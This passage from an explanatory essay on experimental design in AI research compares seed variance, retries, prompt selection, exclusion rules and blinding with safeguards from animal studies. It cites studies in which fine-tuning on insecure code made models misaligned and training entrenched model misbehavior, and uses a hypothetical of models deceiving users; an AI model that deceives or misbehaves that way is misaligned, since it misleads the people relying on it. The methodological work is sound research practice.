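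Schreiber and Goldstein's results depended more on the seed. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap on a ten-point scale was 0.99 and not significant with one seed, and 2.06 and highly significant with the other. Researchers using only one seed could have reached either conclusion. Each significant result also compares one altered model with one control, so the seed may have contributed to some of them.

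The spread also depends on the training method. In one test in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), scores across three seeds ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% with one method but stayed within 1.6 points with two others. Researchers therefore need to measure the spread for their own method instead of using a figure from another.

Developers can train small models with many random seeds, but they can often train the largest models only once. König and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to run the controlled experiment on smaller models and assume that the result carries over. Stroke researchers make a similar assumption when they apply results from rats to patients.

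### Unequal effort

The person running an AI experiment performs no surgery but still makes many decisions that affect the result. A researcher who expects the altered model to misbehave may try harder to make it do so, by improving its prompts, restarting its failed runs or checking more carefully for bugs when it behaves well.

Retries alone can produce large differences between conditions. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. A researcher who retried failures up to four times in one condition and never in the other would create a difference of 18.5 percentage points between identical agents.

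Tuning prompts has a similar but smaller effect. Suppose both models deceive 10% of the time under any phrasing of the task. The researcher tries five phrasings on the altered model, with 100 transcripts each, and keeps the one with the highest rate. That rate will average about 13.5% by luck, while the control, tested with one phrasing, will average 10%. Testing the chosen phrasing again on new transcripts would remove this gap. But if the phrasings do differ in effect, retesting won't make the comparison fair, because the researcher never looked for the phrasing that produces the most deception in the control.

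Dropping runs can also be legitimate or misleading, depending on the question. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained models to misbehave, then tested whether training that rewards consistent answers reduced or worsened the misbehavior. They excluded models that had not learned to misbehave, since there was no misbehavior to change. They also abandoned one kind of misbehavior because the initial training had worked in fewer than 20% of 25 runs.

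Africa and Mani stated these rules, which suit their question. But the same exclusions would badly mislead anyone asking how often the first step makes a model misbehave, because at most four of those 25 runs had worked. Keeping only models that misbehaved at first also makes a later fall in their scores slightly more likely, since some will have scored high by luck.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI researchers favor one condition in these ways. The examples show how large the bias could be, but they can't be used to estimate its usual size.

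### Matching the remedies to the risks

| Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Run each task several times and average by task |
| Changes in a service over time | Use a dated version and mix the two conditions in random order |
| Numerical differences | Use the same hardware, number format and batch size for both |
| Leftover state | Restore the environment before every run |
| Prompts picked for their results | Fix the prompts first, or retest the chosen ones on new transcripts |
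| An unusual training run | Train several seeds per condition |
| More tuning or retrying in one condition | Use one script and the same number of attempts for both |
| Selective exclusion | Write the rule first and report the exclusions in each condition |

Laboratories mix the conditions to avoid operating on all the vehicle mice on one day, and the same remedy applies here. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* advises randomizing the order as well as the groups when researchers process subjects one after another. For a prompt experiment, a script can randomly choose which condition runs first for each task. Altered models take longer to swap on a single machine, so short blocks in random order are more practical.

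With a shared script, both conditions run the same code, and a single setting selects the model or prompt. Separate scripts can diverge, for example if someone raises the time limit in only one of them. A bug in a shared script can still affect the two models differently, as a faulty answer extractor might if one of them formats its answers unusually.

Researchers can commit to their rules and still fix mistakes. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) locked its protocol files before the main runs and allowed only technical repairs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos registered their targets before a later round of training. They reported that one measure had missed its target even though it improved by 9.1 points.

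An exclusion rule can cause attrition bias even when it applies equally to both conditions. If the training makes a model's runs crash more often, dropping every crashed run removes part of the treatment's effect from the results, just as leaving out dead mice can hide a drug's harm. It is safer to count a crash as an outcome, or to report the results with and without the crashed runs.

### Which animal safeguards still apply

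Randomly assigning copies to groups is unnecessary when the copies are identical and each starts fresh. Controls on body temperature, anesthetics and aftercare are unnecessary too. Random assignment matters again when the subjects are different models. König and colleagues point out that newer public models differ from older ones in design and training data, so comparing them can't show whether the design or the data made the newer ones better.

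Several safeguards still apply in a different form. Researchers can randomize the order of the runs. A matching course of harmless training, such as Schreiber and Goldstein's secure code, replaces the sham operation, because any further training can change a model's behavior. Sample-size calculations have to count training runs or tasks instead of transcripts. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), for example, treats the training run as the unit and several saved versions from one run as repeated measurements.

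Blinded scoring and exclusion rules fixed in advance work almost the same way in experiments on copies of one model. Blinding the surgeon is the hardest safeguard to adapt, because whoever builds the altered model knows which one it is. But a colleague can label the two models A and B before handing them to the person who writes the prompts, fixes the bugs and decides which runs to repeat. That person may still guess from the outputs which model was altered, just as a stroke researcher can guess which treatment a rat received if it staggers.
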